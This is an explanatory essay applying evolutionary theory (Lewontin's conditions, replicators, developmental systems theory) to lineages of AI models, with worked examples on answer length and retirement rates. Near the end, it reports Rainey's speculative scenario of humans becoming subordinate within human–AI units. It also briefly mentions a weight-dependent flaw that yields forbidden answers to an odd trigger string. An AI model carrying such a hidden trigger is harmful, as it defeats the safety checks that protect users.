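Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

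- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behavior.
- Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring tend to be alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

He wrote that the population will evolve as long as these principles hold. The third doesn't specify how traits are inherited, so offspring could resemble their parents because of genes, other material in the cell or culture. Individuals also don't have to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

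Lewontin's principles do not include copying, though many of his examples involve it. In test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues, RNA molecules, which are replicators, evolved resistance to a chemical that slows their replication. With the chemical present, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and the resistant type took 2.0. But Lewontin also describes an earlier stage in the origin of life, as the Russian biochemist Alexander Oparin imagined it, in which droplets of mixed chemicals absorbed small molecules, grew and divided. Mixtures that grew faster or broke down less easily became more common, although no molecule in them served as the pattern for another.

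### Resemblance without copies

Tall parents tend to have tall children, but no child is a copy of either parent. For Godfrey-Smith, heredity requires only that parents and offspring be more alike than pairs picked at random from the population. He defines replication more strictly, so that Y is a replicate of X if the two are similar in some relevant respect and X helped to produce Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. A child isn't a replicate of its mother, because she isn't solely responsible for the overall resemblance.

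The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of heredity without faithful copying. A parent of size 0.75 has three offspring, of sizes 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A parent of size 1 has four, two of size 0.75 and two of size 1.25. Only one of the seven offspring is the same size as its parent. But the average size of each parent's offspring equals the parent's size, so heritability, the slope of the line that predicts offspring size from parent size, is 1. The average size rises from 0.875 among the parents to about 0.893 among the offspring because the larger parent had more offspring.

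Height is inherited through genes, so it does not prove that evolution can happen without replicators. Godfrey-Smith therefore imagines an organism whose DNA makes proteins and then breaks down, after which the proteins make new DNA for the next generation. A change at either stage would be passed on. With more such translations, and more outside causes at each step, we could no longer identify any one structure that carries the differences. He thinks much of human culture works like this, and he is cautious in his conclusion about replicators.

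### Three models and their successors

Suppose a company has three models whose answers average 100, 200 and 300 words. It trains a successor to each from scratch, and the successors average 140, 200 and 260 words. The slope is

(260 − 140) / (300 − 100) = 0.6

If the company continues all three lines, the successors average 200 words, the same as before. If it continues only the 300-word line, the average rises to 260, even though the company has copied no weights. Animal breeders predict such a change by multiplying the slope by the selected parent's lead over the average, which here gives 0.6 × 100 = 60 words.

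The successors might resemble their predecessors because the company reused its example answers, gave its raters the same instructions, or trained each new model on text the old one had written. OpenAI describes a similar influence when it says that feedback about GPT-4o shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

How long the gain lasts depends on why the slope is less than 1. Perhaps 40 of the 300-word model's 100 extra words were an accident of its training run, and the other 60 came from example answers that the company keeps using. Later successors should stay near 260 words. Or editors at the company may prefer 200 words and remove 40 percent of any excess each time. The next successor would average 236 words and the one after it about 222, so the gain would fade once selection stopped. We can't tell which case holds from a single slope.

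Meeting Lewontin's conditions does not guarantee change, either. If the successors had averaged 80, 140 and 200 words, the slope would still be 0.6, but continuing only the longest line would leave the average at 200, because a general trend toward shorter answers would have cancelled the effect of selection. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) examines several kinds of problem cases for short summaries like Lewontin's, including one about heredity.

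### Degrees of Darwinian

In his 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith defined a Darwinian population as a collection of things that has the capacity to evolve by natural selection. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* explains that he arranged such populations along a spectrum from paradigm cases to marginal ones. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, discuss the book with him. The philosopher Daniel Dennett lists five of the properties that place a population on the spectrum, and AI models score very differently on them:

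| Property | If it is low | Among AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (*H*) | Adaptations fade faster than they build up | Almost perfect for copied files, uncertain for successors trained from scratch |
| Abundance of variation (*V*) | Selection has little to act on | None in the weights of one fleet, plenty among open derivatives |
| Competition over reproduction (*α*) | One type's gain costs the others nothing | High where models share scarce chips, low for downloads |
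| Smoothness of the fitness landscape (*C*) | Populations get stuck on poor arrangements | Low where a model and a prompt have to change together |
| Dependence of success on an individual's own character (*S*) | Luck or position decides | Low when a default setting chooses the model, higher when customers compare answers |

*S* is the most useful of these for AI. Dennett gives body cells a low *S* because only their location makes them less successful than germ-line cells. A company's default model similarly benefits from its position.

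Philosophers disagree about how much competition matters. Lewontin treats it as optional, whereas *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that reproductive competition is a core attribute of paradigm cases. With open models, one person's download of Qwen doesn't prevent another from downloading Llama, yet the models' shares can still change because people download one more often. This counts as selection under Lewontin's conditions. On Godfrey-Smith's graded view it is still selection, but further from the paradigm than two models competing for the same servers.

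### Does a copy need material from its parent?

When a bacterium divides, each daughter contains some of its parent's material. The philosopher James Griesemer made this material overlap part of his definition of a reproducer. A reproducer's offspring must also develop until they can reproduce.

A new copy of a weight file contains no atoms from the old one, so it fails Griesemer's requirement that offspring contain material from their parents. Godfrey-Smith's main objection to this requirement is that retroviruses fail it too, since their RNA is copied into DNA in the host's cell and then back into RNA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer replied that Godfrey-Smith had read too much into the requirement and that his own main concern was that parents cause their offspring.

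Dennett imagined a couple, Herb and Alice, who have their genomes sequenced. A program mixes the two sequences as sex would, a machine builds DNA to match the result, and a laboratory puts the DNA into an egg, which becomes a boy called Hal. Dennett took the case to show that inheritance is basically the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith agreed that Hal is the couple's child, but replied that the procedure merely uses an information-processing device to re-create a structure. On either view, offspring need not contain material from their parents, so the lack of such overlap is a poor reason to exclude weight files.

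The requirement of development is more helpful, because it separates models that found lineages from quantized files, which multiply but rarely do.

Godfrey-Smith's category of scaffolded reproducers suits weights better. Scaffolded reproducers are reproduced by something else or as part of a larger unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives viruses and chromosomes as examples. A weight file fits because engineers and servers copy it.

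### Developmental systems theory

Developmental systems theory denies that genes have a privileged role in making an organism. It counts genes, the chemistry of the egg, nests, parental care and the surroundings as resources for development. Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray, two of its proponents, argued in 1994 that the whole life cycle is what replicates, and that evolution is the differential replication of life cycles.

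A model also has a life cycle of this kind. Staff collect data, choose a design, train the weights, pay people to rate answers, release the model, study how customers use it and begin again. When a company trains from scratch, this cycle explains why it can produce another capable model. A theory based only on inherited weights could not explain this, because the new model inherits none.

The theory also draws attention to what makes a model resemble its predecessor. Suppose separate teams built the three models in the answer-length example, and each model's style came from its team's taste. If the company keeps the 300-word model on sale but has the 100-word model's team build its replacement, the replacement will probably average about 140 words. The slope of 0.6 describes what happens when the same team builds both a model and its replacement, so it isn't useful for predicting the replacement's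 answer length from its predecessor's when the company changes teams.

Godfrey-Smith has two objections to treating the life cycle as the replicator. Sexual reproduction combines two parents' contributions, so in a varied population each turn of the cycle is unique and cannot persist as a unit. And if every part that reliably recurs counts as a replicator, then thumbs and stomachs do too. Data-center chips are a similar case in AI, because every training run needs them, but a scratch on this year's chip does not appear on next year's.

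He proposes that the life cycle explains how each generation rebuilds something complex, while replicators explain how *differences* pass from one generation to the next. For AI, the test for each component is whether a change to it would reappear in its successor. Changes to a file of example answers usually would, because the company copies the file. So a model trained from scratch may still have replicators in its ancestry, in the data and code instead of the weights. A rater's passing mood would not count as a replicator. Staff taste is a harder case, since new employees learn it partly from colleagues and partly bring their own.

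### Persistence as success

Some accounts of selection don't require parents and offspring. Types that last longer than others become a larger share of what remains. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the population shrinks toward zero if nothing replaces those that disappear. It also describes models in which new entities appear but don't resemble their parents at all, and a modest kind of selection still occurs.

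For example, suppose that every new AI model has an even chance of being reliable, regardless of which models came before it. Each year companies retire 10 percent of the reliable models and 40 percent of the unreliable ones, and launch a new model for each one they retire. The share of reliable models settles at 80 percent. At that point, for every 100 models, companies retire 8 of the 80 reliable ones and 8 of the 20 unreliable ones each year, and half of the 16 replacements are reliable. Most models on the market would be reliable, although no model inherited its reliability. But the share would stay at 80 percent, and the reliable models would never become more reliable.

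*Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Hamant and colleagues, 2026) develops a broader version of this idea, which Wong and colleagues introduced in 2023 as "selection for function". It applies to arrangements of parts that keep forming and differ in how long they hold together, such as tumors, films of bacteria, and chemical networks before life began. The parts may reproduce even though the whole does not. Thomas and colleagues suggest that interactors may come before replicators in some of these systems.

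Agent teams fit this description well. A company's software might assemble a team for each project from whatever models, prompts and tools are available. If teams with a separate checker finish their projects while most others break down within a day, most teams running at any given moment will have a checker, even if the software ignores past results when it assembles the next team. Each team interacts as a whole with its environment, but no team descends from another.

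A chatbot service can persist in a similar way while its owner replaces the weights behind it. ChatGPT, for example, has outlasted many of its models. An explanation of why people still open it would start with their accounts, saved conversations and habits, which survive each replacement, rather than with any single weight file.

Thomas and colleagues offer selection for function as a way of describing systems, not as a new evolutionary process, and say that it needs several coexisting arrangements to compare. Lasting longer can't produce cumulative change unless something keeps supplying new variants. Where heritability is strong, they consider ordinary Darwinian selection the most efficient route to cumulative adaptation. They also acknowledge that critics question how general or useful selection for function is in biology.

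### What would make AI part of a Darwinian population?

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey places today's language models among the things that persist without reproducing, a condition he calls "persistence without descent". Improvements carry over through retraining and updates, so change accumulates in a way that resembles Lamarckian inheritance.

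This describes a company's service better than it describes weights. Open models do have descent, as their family trees show.

Rainey's main question is whether humans and AI could together become a new evolutionary individual, as two ancient microbes did when they merged into the kind of cell that makes up animals and plants. He distinguishes three routes:

- AI persists without reproducing and changes the conditions under which humans evolve.
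- AI lineages reproduce and evolve independently, then form partnerships with humans.
- Children inherit AI systems from their parents, so that the human and the AI pass on together.

Only the last two could give the pair its own line of descent. Rainey illustrates the third with a society that gives each child an AI system derived from those its parents used. Transmission has to follow a stable rule, so that pairs vary, some leave more descendants, and the descendants resemble the pairs they came from. The AI does not have to enter the child's DNA.

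The difference in pace between model replacement and human reproduction is a serious obstacle. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 641 days, and a human generation lasts 25 years or more. A provider might replace the weights behind a child's assistant dozens of times before the child became a parent. If every family received the same new weights, differences between their assistants could survive only in notes, settings and other records. Selection on human–AI pairs would then act on those records and on the people, and the weights would be part of the shared environment.

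Rainey's example of businesses avoids this delay. Firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, knowledge and training methods became part of a portable AI system, its owners could install that system in a new place and hire new people to work with it. Suppose repair companies open branches this way, and each branch keeps its parent's method of scheduling jobs. If companies with better methods open more branches, those methods spread by selection among firms, even if every firm rents the same model from the same provider.

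Rainey warns that selection on human–AI combinations would not favor humans just because humans made the AI. When two microbes merged in the ancient past, one gave rise to the cell's nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could likewise end up essential but subordinate. This would follow only if human–AI combinations reproduced as units, and Rainey calls the analysis speculative.

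### What exact copying adds

Defenders of replicators can grant that selection sometimes works without them and still argue that it achieves little. Return to the company with the 200-word house style. Each round it trains three candidates from the model it kept last time. One comes out at the expected length, one is 100 words shorter and one is 100 words longer, and the company keeps the longest. The expected length is 200 words plus the slope times the parent's excess over 200:

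| Slope | Kept model, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 words | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 360 | 418 | 448 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 390 | 544 | 851 |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 600 | 1,200 |

With a slope of 0.6, the kept model never gets beyond 450 words, because the pull toward house style eventually removes as much as selection adds. A slope of 1 preserves every gain, so the next can build on it. An adaptation that takes a thousand small improvements needs a slope close to 1.

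A slope of 1 does not strictly require copies, as the encyclopedia's seven offspring show, but it is much easier to achieve with them, especially for many traits at once. Maynard Smith and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argued that continuing evolution needs replicators with an indefinitely large number of possible states. According to Godfrey-Smith, they cautiously argued that, in chemistry, only the copying of nucleic acids such as DNA can reliably transmit such an open-ended range of states. They thought human language was the only other system with similar power.

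This argument strongly favors weights. Answer length is a single number that a team can write down and aim for. But a model with 100 billion weights also has many small skills that nobody has listed, such as knowing which of two obscure software libraries fails on old computers. Copying the weight file preserves all of them, while a successor trained from scratch regains only those that its data and training happen to teach again.

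Another defense of replicators concerns explanation. Pierrick Bourrat argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that when offspring differ from their parents, the result mixes selection with something like mutation. Replicators show what selection would do by itself. In the original example, keeping only the 300-word model raises the average by 100 words, and imperfect inheritance then takes away 40. The replicator analysis isolates the gain of 100, while Lewontin's conditions describe the net gain of 60. On this view, the two approaches need not conflict, and replication is a special case of heredity.

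Replication may also be a special case that selection tends to produce. In Bourrat's simulations, populations that began with no heritability evolved toward replication once small mutations could raise or lower the fidelity of inheritance. Copying also became more accurate in Hintze's breeding experiments, though if every copy were exact, selection would have no new variation to act on.

### If every copy were deleted

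Suppose a court ordered a company to delete all copies of a closed model's weights but let it keep the training data, the code and the service. The company then trains a replacement from scratch. The replacement would probably have a similar manner and typical answer length, because the company kept the examples and instructions that produced them. Most customers would probably stay too, if the replacement was good enough. A flaw that depended on the exact weights, such as giving forbidden answers in response to one odd string of characters, might well be gone.

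Replicator theory is the best guide to that flaw and to the spread of open models through copying and fine-tuning. Lewontin's conditions suit the manner and the answer length better, because these traits can pass down a line of models that share no weights. Developmental systems theory helps identify what carried these traits. An account based on persistence is enough to explain the customers' loyalty to the service.

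For many traits it isn't obvious which account applies, but a developer could test this by training two models with the same recipe from different random starting weights. Suppose the two models' answers differ in length by 10 words on average, while those of models from different recipes differ by 100. The recipe then largely determines answer length, and selection could act on that trait without any copying of weights. But if the two models fail on completely different problems, only copying the weights will preserve each model's particular failures.
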